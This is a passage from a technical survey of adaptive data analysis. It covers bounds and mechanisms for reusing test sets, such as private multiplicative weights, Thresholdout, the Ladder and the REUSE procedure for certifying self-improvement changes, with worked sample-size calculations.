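At smaller tolerances, the analyst can confine the attack to a fraction 5α of the population by making every query 0 on the rest. An error of α in the overall average is then an error of 1/5 within that fraction, which contains only about 5αn of the server's n examples. The server can withstand about (5αn)² queries, so to handle k queries it needs n to be at least of order √k/α. At α = 0.02, for instance, only about 1,000 of a server's 10,000 examples help it withstand the attack.

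### Encrypted queries and the computational barrier

This argument has a gap. The server can evaluate a query on any example, including examples outside its sample, and the marks there give it new information about the population. A server that simply averages over its sample doesn't use this information, but a lower bound has to cover servers that do.

Hardt and Ullman close the gap with encryption. Every example in the population consists of an identification number and a secret key. The query lists every example's mark, each encrypted with that example's key, and its value on an example is the mark that the example's key decrypts. The server holds only the keys of the examples in its sample, so it can decrypt only their marks.

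With short keys, a server with unlimited computing power could break the encryption by trying every key, so the result applies only to servers that run in a reasonable time. It also assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Under that assumption, Steinke and Ullman prove that no efficient mechanism can answer more than about n² arbitrary adaptive queries. The Gaussian mechanism efficiently answers about n² queries at a constant tolerance, so other efficient mechanisms can do little better at that tolerance.

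The barrier also affects whether a test set can be kept secret. A server can give its examples the full protection of differential privacy below about n² queries, but beyond that, some analyst can work out nearly the whole sample of any efficient server that stays accurate.

If each key contains fresh random bits for every query, no amount of computing power can break the encryption. Each example must then be about k bits long, so log|X| must be at least of order k, which is why the lower bound contains the minimum of √k and √log|X|. Many kinds of data have examples this long. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, has 24,576 bits.

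### Private multiplicative weights

When the examples are shorter than k bits, a server with enough computing power can answer far more than n² queries. Private multiplicative weights, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum devised in 2010, requires a complete list of the possible examples. The server keeps a guess at the population, which assigns a probability to every example on the list. At first all these probabilities are equal. For each query q, the server then takes the following steps:

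1. It predicts the answer by averaging q over its guess.
2. It compares the prediction with the sample average, adds noise to both the difference and the threshold, and checks only whether the difference is too large.
3. If the difference is small enough, it reports the prediction.
4. If not, it reports the sample average plus noise and corrects the guess. When the prediction was too low, it multiplies the probability of each possible example x by exp(α·q(x)). When the prediction was too high, it uses exp(−α·q(x)). It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

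Suppose the query is a model's accuracy, the guess predicts 0.5 and the population value is 0.8. With α = 0.1, the correction multiplies the probability of every question the model gets right by about 1.105, which raises the prediction to 0.525. If the analyst repeated the query, the server would have to correct its guess again.

The privacy loss depends on the number of corrections and hardly at all on the number of queries. The noisy check in step 2 causes the same privacy loss however many predictions pass before one fails. A prediction that passes comes from the guess alone, so reporting it reveals nothing more about the sample.

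To bound the number of corrections, we measure the distance from the guess Q to the population P by the relative entropy, the sum of P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible examples. It starts at no more than ln|X|, because the first guess is uniform, and it can never fall below 0. In the version that Gribelyuk and colleagues analyse, a correction in the right direction changes it by at most

−α·|q(P) − q(Q)| + α²/8.

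The server makes a correction only when the gap |q(P) − q(Q)| is at least 7α/16, unless the noise is unusually large. Each correction therefore reduces the relative entropy by at least α²/4, so the server makes at most 4 ln|X|/α² corrections. If each example consists of 20 yes-or-no attributes, |X| is about a million and ln|X| is about 13.9. At α = 0.1 the server makes at most 5,545 corrections, even if the analyst asks a billion queries.

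To estimate the sample size, we replace k in √k/α² with the number of corrections, which gives √log|X|/α³. We then multiply by a factor of log k because all the noisy checks have to be reliable at once. Bassily and colleagues prove a bound of this form, √log|X| · log k/α³, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

The drawback is the running time, which is polynomial in |X| because the server must update a probability for every possible example. The server could easily store these probabilities for a million examples, but not for all images of 24,576 bits. If one-way functions exist, no fast version can work for every population, because it would efficiently answer far more than n² queries, which the computational barrier rules out.

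### Well-spread populations

The barrier does not rule out fast methods that work only on some populations. The attack uses a population of 2,000n examples with secret keys, scattered among an enormous number of possible examples. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, February 2026) gives an efficient mechanism for more evenly spread populations.

The mechanism requires a reference distribution from which the server can draw unlimited examples. The population is λ-dense if no example is more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in the reference distribution. For instance, an evaluator may have a program that generates test inputs but need expensive labelling to learn the correct yes-or-no answers. The reference distribution can then label each input by a fair coin flip, which makes each correctly labelled input twice as likely in the population as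 in the reference distribution, so λ is 1/2. If the population is instead what an unknown filter keeps from a known supply, and the filter keeps at least a tenth, λ is at least 0.1.

For k adaptive yes-or-no queries, Huh's mechanism needs a sample of order

log(k/α)/(λα⁴) + log(1/β)/α².

Its running time is polynomial in k, 1/α, 1/λ and the number of bits needed to generate an example. Like private multiplicative weights, it predicts each answer and corrects itself only when it errs, but it stores the queries that led to corrections instead of |X| probabilities. A weighted sum of these queries describes how the guess differs from the reference distribution. To predict an answer, the server draws examples from the reference distribution and averages over them with the corresponding weights. It makes at most on the order of 1/(λα²) corrections.

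The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, not differential privacy. Because corrections are rare, a short record of when they happened and in which direction is enough to reconstruct the whole series of queries. The record has on the order of log(k/α)/(λα²) bits, so we can list every possible record in advance and apply the two bounds to all the queries they could produce. The same argument limited the majority vote to 2ᵏ possible models. Dividing the number of bits by α² gives the first term of the sample size.

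Because of the factor 1/α⁴, small tolerances require many samples. The method is also useless for populations like the one in the attack. If the reference distribution there is uniform over all possible examples, λ is 2,000n/|X|, which is practically zero. The method does cover adaptive queries, whereas the accuracy guarantee for Hardt and Rothblum's own efficient version for smooth data covered only queries fixed in advance.

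### The cost of staying close to the sample

The Gaussian mechanism and private multiplicative weights both give answers that are close to the sample averages as well as to the population values. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that every mechanism with both kinds of accuracy needs at least on the order of

√log|X| · log k/α³

examples, apart from a factor of log(1/α). This is almost exactly what private multiplicative weights uses. For an unrestricted domain, where |X| can be as large as the analyst likes, Kobbi Nissim and others had already shown that such mechanisms need on the order of √k/α² examples, which the Gaussian mechanism achieves.

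Lyu and Talwar's attack also gives every example a score, but the analyst then turns the scores into a query. The scores average zero over the population and clearly more than zero over the sample. The analyst scales them, cuts off the extremes, and asks for their average. If the sample is too small, the population and sample averages of the query differ by an amount of order α, and no single answer can be close enough to both.

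A server could escape this attack by answering every query from a small part of its sample. A few examples would then have very large scores, and once the analyst capped them, the average score over the whole sample would be close to zero. To prevent this, Lyu and Talwar disguise the attributes of every example with a random mask. The analyst removes the mask one attribute at a time, over about log|X| rounds, and stops removing it from examples whose scores are already high. The server gets no further information from those examples and has to use the others.

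An evaluator needs only the population value, so the answers do not have to match the sample. Sample splitting computes each answer from one part of the data, so the answer may differ from the average over the full sample. Lyu and Talwar saw that a more sophisticated method might also give up accuracy on the sample and so avoid their main bound. They left open whether the bound would still hold for mechanisms that are accurate only on the population.

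### Reweighting the sample

In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues settled this with a mechanism that is accurate on the population but not necessarily on the sample. For any domain, it answers k adaptive queries from a sample of order

(√k/α + 1/α²) · log⁵(k/(αβ)).

This matches the lower bound for an unrestricted domain, apart from the logarithms. ChatGPT contributed ideas to the mechanism. A system built on Gemini 4 independently proved all of the paper's results, and the proof checker Lean verified the main results.

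Earlier methods needed more examples because they tracked sample averages, which a transcript with privacy parameter ε can bias by about ε. Both ε and the noise, about √k/(nε), therefore had to stay below α. With ε fixed at a constant such as 0.3 while α shrank, keeping the noise below α would take only about √k/α examples, but the sample averages could then be off by as much as 0.3.

Gribelyuk and colleagues allow the sample averages to be biased and correct the bias with weights. Suppose half the questions in the population are hard, and a model gets every easy question right but only 40% of the hard ones, so its average over the population is 0.7. If, given the transcript, each question in the sample is hard with probability 0.6, the expected sample average is 0.64. Weighting each hard question by 5/6 and each easy one by 5/4 brings the expected average back to 0.7. The same weights correct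 every other query that depends only on whether a question is hard.

The right weight for an example is its probability in the population divided by its probability given the transcript. When δ is 0, differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so no weight has to be extreme. When δ is positive, a few ratios can fall outside this range, but truncating them reduces accuracy only slightly. Gribelyuk and colleagues prove that if the sample size is at least of order log(k)/α², then with high probability a single set of nearly equal weights gives accurate answers to all k of the analyst's queries.

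The server can't calculate these weights because the population is unknown, but it can find usable ones by correcting its errors. If a reliable source reports that the weighted average for a query is too low, the server gives more weight to the examples with high grades on that query, while a penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from equal. A measure of how far the server still has to go starts at no more than ε² and falls by an amount of order α² with each correction. At constant ε, the server therefore makes at most on the order of 1/α² corrections.

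Private multiplicative weights makes on the order of log|X|/α² corrections, because its guess has to cover every possible example. The new mechanism adjusts only the weights of examples it already holds, so the domain size |X| does not affect the number of corrections.

### A hierarchy of sample blocks

The server still needs a reliable way to detect its mistakes. It could set aside a second block of examples and compare its predictions with the ordinary average over that block. But each correction reveals something about the second block, which has to remain accurate through about 1/α² corrections. This method uses ordinary averages, so its ε has to be about α. It would need on the order of √(1/α²)/α² = 1/α³ examples by the older formula, with the number of corrections in place of k.

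The mechanism avoids this by letting the second block learn weights too, with a third block to check it, and so on. The number of blocks grows only with log(1/α). From each block to the next, the limit on ε halves and the limit on the number of corrections falls by a factor of four. The number of examples a block needs is proportional to the square root of its number of corrections divided by ε, so these changes cancel, and every checking block needs about 1/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

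The last block, called the anchor, always gives its examples equal weight. Its ε has to be as small as α, but the block is used in so few corrections that this doesn't require too many samples. Only the first block releases answers to the analyst, and the noise on those k answers accounts for the term √k/α.

When a query arrives, every block computes its own weighted average. The server compares neighbouring blocks in order, starting with the first two, and adds noise to each comparison. If two neighbours disagree by more than a threshold, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The server therefore adjusts the weights of both to bring their predictions closer together, with a smaller adjustment for the higher block and none for the anchor, then starts again from the first pair. When all neighbours agree, it reports the first block's prediction plus noise. The first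 block is accurate because the anchor is accurate and each block is close to the next.

In the running case, the construction has 11 blocks and a disagreement threshold of about 0.0023. The first two blocks may need up to about 3.1 million corrections, but the last learned block and the anchor need at most 11. These limits hold for any number of queries.

The privacy guarantee depends on the number of corrections, and the bound on corrections depends on privacy, so the proof has to avoid a circular argument. Gribelyuk and colleagues first analyse a version of the mechanism that is private by design because it stops after a fixed number of corrections. They then use that privacy to show that the mechanism very probably never reaches the limit.

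### Known finite domains

The new mechanism also improves private multiplicative weights. Gribelyuk and colleagues use it to check the predictions and supply the corrected answers, so it handles on the order of log|X|/α² corrections instead of k queries. Substituting this for k in √k/α gives √(log|X|)/α², which improves on the older version by a factor of 1/α.

They had asked whether √log|X|/α + 1/α² examples would be enough when the domain is finite and known, as the older lower bound seemed to permit. Two further theorems by Lyu and Talwar, which don't assume sample accuracy, imply that this would not be enough when the number of queries, k, is large. Every mechanism then needs on the order of √log|X| · log k/α² examples, up to a factor of log(1/α). For k up to about log|X|/α², every mechanism needs on the order of √k/α examples, up to the same factor.

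The table leaves out logarithms of k and 1/α, as well as the 1/α² that every mechanism needs. The rows for a known finite domain assume that k is at least about log|X|/α².

| Domain | Answers must be close to | Lower bound | Mechanism that nearly reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Sample and population | √k/α² | Gaussian mechanism |
| Unrestricted | Population only | √k/α | Gribelyuk and colleagues |
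| Known and finite | Sample and population | √log\|X\|/α³ | Private multiplicative weights |
| Known and finite | Population only | √log\|X\|/α² | Gribelyuk and colleagues, with multiplicative weights |

For known finite domains, the remaining gap in sample size is therefore only logarithmic. The running time is a more serious limitation, because the improved version still stores a probability for every possible example. Researchers also don't know how many kinds of population besides Huh's well-spread ones allow a fast method.

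The logarithms matter a lot in practice. For 10,000 queries in the running case, log⁵(k/(αβ)) is about 640,000, while replacing √k/α² with √k/α + 1/α² saves only a factor of about nine. With the block sizes from the proof, an evaluator would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ examples in total, compared with 6.5 million for sample splitting. Gribelyuk and colleagues didn't try to make the constants in those block sizes small, so nobody yet knows how many examples a tuned version would need.

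## Guarantees that need fewer samples because less is revealed

The mechanisms described so far answer every query with a number, but a developer who only wants to know whether a change helped needs just a yes or no. An analyst can fit a query to the sample only by using what the answers reveal, so a server that reveals less can give guarantees with fewer examples.

A single exact sample average can reveal the whole sample. If the possible examples are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a query can assign the value (n + 1)⁻ʲ to example j. Multiplying the average by the sample size n gives a sum whose digits in base n + 1 count how often each possible example occurs in the sample. The analyst can then choose a second query that is 1 on the sampled examples and 0 elsewhere. For this reason, when Liu and colleagues bound the error of answering adaptive queries with sample averages, they assume the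 averages are rounded.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a mechanism called Thresholdout that mostly confirms what the analyst already knows. The analyst can use a training set freely, while the server keeps a separate holdout set. The server starts with a threshold T, such as 0.04, and a budget of ℓ corrections. For each query it does the following:

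1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It adds random noise to T and checks whether the two averages differ by more than this noisy threshold.
3. If they don't, it returns the training average unchanged.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

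Suppose a model scores 0.83 on the training set and 0.81 on the holdout set. The server will probably return 0.83, which the developer could have computed without the server. If another model scores 0.95 on the training set and 0.80 on the holdout set, the server returns a number near 0.80 and deducts from the budget.

A confirmation discloses only that the two averages were close. As in private multiplicative weights, checks that pass add almost nothing to the privacy loss, which depends on the number of corrections. For k checks with at most ℓ corrections, Feldman and Steinke give the sample size as

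√ℓ · log(k)/α²,

up to smaller logarithmic factors. The number of checks can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number of corrections is at most of order n².

Raising T uses up the budget more slowly but makes the confirmed answers less accurate, since a training average can be off by about T without triggering a correction. Dwork and colleagues' theorem also has large constants, so it requires about 4.5 million examples for 100 checks in the running case, even with T = 0. The researchers don't intend the proof's noise levels for direct use, and in a synthetic test with 10,000 holdout examples they prevented overfitting with less noise than the proof requires.

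Feldman and Steinke let the analyst submit any guess along with the query, so the value to be checked doesn't have to come from a training set. They also use the stable median to extend the method to statistics other than averages. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) describes a similar mechanism that splits its own data into two sets and adds noise even to the answers that pass the check. With n examples, it can answer a number of fixed queries exponential in n and at least about n² adaptive ones, even if the queries aren't labeled as fixed or adaptive.

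### Counting transcripts

The same idea works without noise or privacy. Suppose the server's answers take up B bits in total. Once we fix the training data and the analyst's random choices, each possible transcript leads the analyst to one particular next query. There are at most 2ᴮ transcripts, so we could list all these queries before drawing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then cover the whole list if

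n ≥ (B ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2α²).

The same argument limited the majority vote of random guessers. If a developer submits 100 models and the server only accepts or rejects each one, B is 100, and 3,651 examples are enough for a final model that the developer builds from those replies. Sample splitting needs 41,500 examples for 100 queries, although it also reports a score for each.

The server reveals even less if it rarely accepts. If it stops after the fifth acceptance, a transcript of 100 rounds only records which rounds, at most five, ended in acceptance. There are about 79 million such transcripts, or 26 bits, and 1,094 examples are enough. With 10,000 rounds and the same limit, 2,248 examples are enough.

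| What the server discloses over 100 rounds | Possible transcripts | Examples needed for a query chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 185 |
| Accept or reject, with at most five acceptances | 79 million | 1,094 |
| Accept or reject | 2¹⁰⁰ | 3,651 |
| Scores to the nearest percentage point | 101¹⁰⁰ | about 23,300 |
| Exact scores on right-or-wrong questions | (n + 1)¹⁰⁰ | about 54,700 |

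These figures cover only the final query. To cover the 100 submitted models as well, the two accept-or-reject cases need 1,236 and 3,685 examples.

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version. If a bad outcome has probability at most β for every fixed query, its probability for a query chosen using a B-bit transcript is at most 2ᴮβ. The result doesn't require independent examples or queries with low sensitivity. They apply it to SparseValidate, a mechanism that lets the analyst ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set until a fixed number of answers have been "yes". For example, an analyst could fit a statistical model to the training data and ask whether fitting it to the holdout data gives very different parameters.

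This makes pass-or-fail certificates safer. Suppose a server certifies models that score above 0.8 on 10,000 questions and stops after 100 submissions or five certificates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed model with a population value of 0.75 or less passes with probability at most e⁻⁵⁰. Multiplying by 79 million transcripts and 100 rounds gives a chance below one in 500 billion that any such model gets a certificate. But with 1,000 questions, the bound for a fixed model is only e⁻⁵, and the same multiplication gives a bound above 1, which is no guarantee.

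### The Ladder

A competition needs to report scores as well as decisions. In *The Ladder*, the server reports a new score only when a submission beats the participant's record by more than a step size η, which the organiser chooses. It rounds the score to the nearest multiple of η and reports the result as the new record. Otherwise, it repeats the old record. With η = 0.02 and a record of 0.70, a submission that scores 0.715 gets the reply 0.70, and one that scores 0.735 gets 0.74.

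The record can rise at most about 1/η times, so a transcript is determined by which submissions raised it and to what values. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits for k submissions. In the running case, a step of 0.02 leaves 0.08 of the tolerance for sampling error. The replies then form a sequence of multiples of 0.02 that never decreases. Counting these sequences directly gives a requirement of about 7,600 examples for 100 submissions and 25,100 for 10,000.

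A smaller η makes the reported record more precise but allows more transcripts. With the best choice of η, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the required sample size grows roughly as log(k)/α³. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can have an error below order √(log(k)/n), even for models fixed in advance. They leave open whether the gap between the two rates can be closed.

The Ladder guarantees only that the reported record is close to the highest population value among the models submitted so far, and it gives a weak submission no score of its own. The lower bounds on mechanisms that answer every query therefore don't apply to it, and it can handle far more than n² submissions efficiently and without random noise.

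It also defeats the majority vote of random guessers. The i-th guesser has the best score so far with probability 1/i, so only about five of 100 guessers set a record, even without a minimum step. The analyst learns nothing about the others and has only a few useful votes to combine.

Organisers may not know in advance which step size suits a competition. Blum and Hardt therefore give a version that sets the step to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the new model's grades and the record holder's. If two models disagree on 4% of 10,000 questions, s is about 0.2 and the new model must lead by more than 0.002, or 20 questions. This rule resembles a significance test at the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the models depend on the sample and it doesn't correct for repeated testing.

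They replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version. The rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder preserved a good leaderboard but doesn't test whether it can correct one distorted by overfitting.

The guarantee weakens if one participant opens several accounts, because each account receives its own series of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that M accounts require a sample of order M/α³, up to logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt's alternative is to run one Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team.

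### AI agents that reuse a benchmark

Bertran and colleagues reduce the Ladder's reply to one bit, which tells an AI research agent only whether its latest model beat the record. They allow up to 50 submissions and stop after seven records. The first submission always sets a record, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions. With 5,000 validation examples, the first record score is within 2.4 percentage points of its population value and the seventh is within 4.7. These bounds hold for all the records together with 95% confidence. On all eight of their tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw the scores.

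An agent can also use a benchmark to decide which changes to make to itself. An error bar on each version's score doesn't show that a small change was an improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called REUSE. With probability at least 1 − β, every change REUSE accepts raises the population value.

In each round, the agent proposes up to K modified versions of the current system. It may use separate development data and the earlier decisions, but it never sees a score from the evaluation set. REUSE counts the evaluation tasks that only the new version solves and those that only the current system solves. If the new version is no better, each disagreement favours it with probability at most 1/2. REUSE therefore calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many wins from the same number of disagreements,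 and accepts the new version only if this probability is small enough.

The limit depends on how many decision histories are possible. If the system has accepted p changes before round t, those changes could have occurred in C(t − 1, p) sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each could have been any of K candidates, which gives C(t − 1, p)·Kᵖ histories. Each history determines the next K candidates without further reference to the evaluation set. REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of

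β / (t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)).

These probabilities sum to at most β over all rounds, histories and candidates. REUSE allots part of each probability to the coin test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If several versions pass, it accepts the one with the largest gain on the evaluation set. It adds the lower bounds of the accepted changes to a running total, which it hides from the agent. This total is a certified lower bound on how much the system has improved since the start.

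The evidence required to pass rises quickly over the rounds. With eight candidates per round, β = 0.05 and half of each allowance assigned to the coin test, a version in the first round can pass by solving 11 additional tasks and losing none. In round 100, after five accepted changes, it would have to solve 69 more, also losing none. If the two systems disagree on 10% of tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect with 2,000 examples rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 6.9 in round 100. With 10,000 examples, it rises from 1.2 to 3.1. Sun and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a class of threshold-based rules.

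They tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, with 30 runs at each sample size. They measured real improvement on 50,000 separate examples and called an accepted change false if it brought no real improvement. The table gives gains in percentage points and the total number of false changes over 30 runs.

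| Rule for accepting a change | Gain, n = 2,000 | False changes | Gain, n = 10,000 | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive gain on the evaluation set | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| 5% divided equally among all comparisons | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted by the simplest rule at n = 2,000 were false, yet its final systems were as good as those from REUSE. Its final gains on the evaluation set overstated the real ones by only 0.43 points, so the false changes did little lasting harm. REUSE had the advantage of accepting fewer changes, about three per run instead of 13, and all of its changes were real. Its lead over the equal division at n = 2,000 is harder to explain. The way REUSE allocates errors may not be the whole reason, because later in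 a run it requires stronger evidence than the equal division does. The experiment covers only one task.

### A few rounds of adaptivity

An analyst who asks queries in large batches can use the answers only between batches. Two rounds are enough for the majority vote to make exact averages unreliable, but other mechanisms can take advantage of a small number of rounds. The error bound quoted earlier from Liu and colleagues, r√(ln k)/√n for k queries in r rounds, is looser than the original result.

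Dwork and colleagues, in their first paper on adaptive analysis, proved that a sample of order r·log(k)/α² is enough. The version in Liu and colleagues' paper corresponds to r²·log(k)/α². Sample splitting achieves the smaller sample size if the server has access to the round boundaries. The original mechanism, EffectiveRounds, works without that information.

EffectiveRounds divides part of its data into r blocks and answers queries with exact averages from the first. It checks each answer against a separate block, using noisy comparisons like Thresholdout's. If the two disagree, the analyst has probably overfitted to the current block, so EffectiveRounds discards it and moves to the next. Because it uses up a block only when adaptivity has caused a large error, an analyst who adapts often but harmlessly may need only a few blocks.

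Unknown round boundaries greatly increase the number of examples needed in practice. The earlier case of 100 queries in five rounds of 20 needed 2,075 examples when the boundaries were known, but needs millions when they aren't, using the constants given for EffectiveRounds.

AdaptFun, Liu and colleagues' tool for counting rounds, can help an evaluator choose between these methods before collecting answers. It builds a graph of the variables in an analysis program, with an arrow wherever one value can affect another, directly or by deciding which branch runs. It also calculates how many times each loop can repeat. The number of rounds is at most the largest number of query results on any path through this graph. The tool can only follow dependencies in the code, so it does not count the round added when a developer reads the results and rewrites the program.

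### Counting compared with privacy

A limit on the number of bits revealed does not imply differential privacy, or vice versa. A reply that states whether one particular example is in the sample takes a single bit but violates differential privacy. A score with Gaussian noise can be differentially private even if the server reports it to 20 decimal places, which allows an enormous number of possible transcripts.

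Dwork and colleagues combine the two through approximate max-information, which measures in bits how much a transcript can raise the probability of a bad outcome. Apart from a small allowance for failure, a B-bit transcript contributes about B bits. An (ε, 0)-differentially private procedure run on n independent examples contributes at most

1.44 · (ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/γ)/2))

bits, where γ is the allowed failure probability. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, that is about 3 bits for ε = 0.01 and 96 bits for ε = 0.1. The contributions add up even when the analyst chooses each step after seeing the last, so a server can give some private answers and some short ones and still calculate a guarantee for the whole series.

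Counting is usually better when answers are short or informative answers are rare. With at most five corrections in 100 checks, the counting bound requires 1,094 examples, or about 2,250 if the server also returns each corrected score to the nearest percentage point. The published constants for Thresholdout give a requirement of millions of examples. Counting also works for correlated examples and for statistics with high sensitivity, as long as each query would be accurate if the analyst had fixed it in advance.

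Bounds from differential privacy need fewer samples than counting when the server must give many informative answers. For k checks with ℓ corrections, counting needs on the order of ℓ·log(k)/α² examples, while Thresholdout's requirement grows only with √ℓ. But the privacy bounds have larger constants, so they become smaller only after many queries. At a tolerance of 0.1, counting needs about 35 examples for each accept-or-reject answer, and the bound for the Gaussian mechanism becomes smaller only after more than 100,000 queries. If the server reports scores to the nearest percentage point, counting needs about 230 examples per answer, and the Gaussian mechanism's bound becomes smaller after a few thousand queries.

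## Calculated sample sizes: where each bound wins

The table below shows how many examples an evaluator needs in the running case, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The numbers are this report's own calculations. The columns for fixed queries and sample splitting use Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. The last column uses the formula that Jung and colleagues derive from their transfer theorem for the Gaussian mechanism, with the best noise level for each row.

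| Queries, k | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, sample splitting | Adaptive, Gaussian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | 79,400 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 272,000 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6,450,000 | 923,000 |

Going from 100 queries to 10,000 multiplies the required sample size by 1.6 for fixed queries, by 155 for sample splitting and by nearly 12 for the Gaussian mechanism. Square-root growth alone would give the Gaussian mechanism a factor of 10. The rest comes from keeping the noise in all 10,000 answers within bounds at once.

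For a single query, the Gaussian mechanism needs 35 times as many examples as Hoeffding's inequality. The mechanism adds noise to protect against queries that depend on earlier answers, so the noise has no benefit when there is only one query.

### The row for 100 queries

For fixed queries, Hoeffding's formula gives ln(2 × 100/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²) = 414.7, or 415 examples, and sample splitting needs 100 times as many.

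For the Gaussian mechanism, Jung and colleagues bound the population error by the sum of a noise margin, a bias term e^ε − 1, and 6δ/β. A numerical search finds the noise level σ and the δ that bring this sum to 0.1 with the fewest examples. For 100 queries it gives n = 79,400, σ = 0.00996 and δ = 0.00005. The three terms are then as follows:

1. **Noise.** A normally distributed quantity strays more than 5.026 standard deviations from its mean with probability δ/k = 5 × 10⁻⁷. All 100 answers are therefore within 5.026 × 0.00996 = 0.0501 of the sample averages, except with probability δ.
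2. **Bias.** The quantity ρ = k/(2n²σ²) is 100/(2 × 79,400² × 0.00996²) = 0.0000800. The privacy parameter is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(√(πρ)/δ)) = 0.0430, so e^ε − 1 = 0.0439.
3. **Rare failures.** 6δ/β = 6 × 0.00005/0.05 = 0.0060.

They add up to 0.1000.

### Where the Gaussian mechanism overtakes splitting

At 300 queries, splitting needs 141,000 examples and the Gaussian mechanism needs about 143,000. At 400 queries, splitting needs 194,000 and the Gaussian mechanism 167,000. The two methods need the same number of examples, about 145,000, at about 310 queries.

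As the tolerance α gets stricter, both sample requirements grow roughly as 1/α², so the number of queries at which they are equal hardly changes. With a tolerance of 0.02, they are equal at about 330 queries, where each method needs 3.9 million examples.

These figures assume that every query may depend on all the earlier answers. The first experiment by Liu and colleagues had 401 queries, but only the last one depended on earlier results. If the queries are averages of grades between 0 and 1, an evaluator who knows this structure can split the data into two parts of 485 examples each. The Gaussian mechanism needs 167,000 examples to give the same guarantee as these 970.

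The table leaves out mechanisms whose guarantees have unstated constants. One is the server in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023), which adds no noise. For each query, it draws some examples at random from its sample, turns each grade into a vote that is 1 with probability equal to the grade and 0 otherwise, and reports the share of 1s. The random choice of examples hides enough about the sample to reduce the required sample size to order √k/α², up to logarithmic factors. The server also takes less computing time because it looks at only about n/√k examples per query. It can stop drawing early once it has enough votes to answer the query, as long as the total number of votes over all queries stays within a limit.

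### The published curves

Jung and colleagues plot how many queries each bound allows for test sets of 200,000 to 1.6 million examples. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar chart with its own improved bounds added. The next table recalculates four of the bounds for the Gaussian mechanism. With 1.6 million examples, sample splitting allows about 2,750 queries.

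| Bound | Queries allowed by 1.6 million examples | Examples at which it overtakes splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Original theorem of Dwork and colleagues | 70 | about 90 million |
| Theorem of Bassily and colleagues, with constants optimised by Rogers and colleagues | 4,700 | about 930,000 |
| Jung and colleagues | 28,000 | about 145,000 |
| Rogers and colleagues | 52,000 | about 85,000 |

(Two formulas in the paper by Rogers and colleagues seem to contain slips, which these figures correct. The optimised version of the older theorem lacks a factor of k inside a logarithm, and their own bound has a noise term half as large as the stated noise implies.)

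The bound by Rogers and colleagues needs fewer examples than the one by Jung and colleagues in most of the running case. It requires about 61,000 examples for 100 queries, 200,000 for 1,000 and 672,000 for 10,000. It starts to need fewer examples than splitting at just under 200 queries.

This advantage depends on the failure probability β. Rogers and colleagues first bound the mean squared error by limiting how much information the answers reveal about the sample. They then apply Chebyshev's inequality, so their error bound grows with 1/√β. For 1,000 queries, reducing β from 5% to 0.5% raises the sample size they require from 200,000 to 737,000. The sample size Jung and colleagues require rises only from 272,000 to 342,000, because it depends on β logarithmically.

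### Why the same growth rate gives such different numbers

Three of the bounds in the table above grow at the same rate, √k/α² up to logarithms, but they start to beat splitting at sizes ranging from 85,000 to 930,000 examples. The original theorem's rate is only slightly worse, at √k/α^2.5.

Suppose k queries need ak examples in total with splitting and b√k with a privacy bound. The privacy bound is smaller when k exceeds (b/a)², so doubling b quadruples both the number of queries and the number of examples at the crossover. For 100 queries, a is 415 and b is 7,940 under the bound from Jung and colleagues. Their ratio is about 19, which would put the crossover at 366 queries if a and b stayed fixed. The crossover comes slightly earlier because a grows proportionally faster than b as k increases.

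Most of the 7,940 comes from four factors:

- 100 from 1/α², which every method shares
- 4 from dividing the tolerance between noise and bias
- about 5 from keeping all 100 noise values within bounds
- about 3.4 from the formula for ε, which has to allow for unusually revealing transcripts

Their product is 6,800. The tolerance set aside for rare failures accounts for most of the difference.

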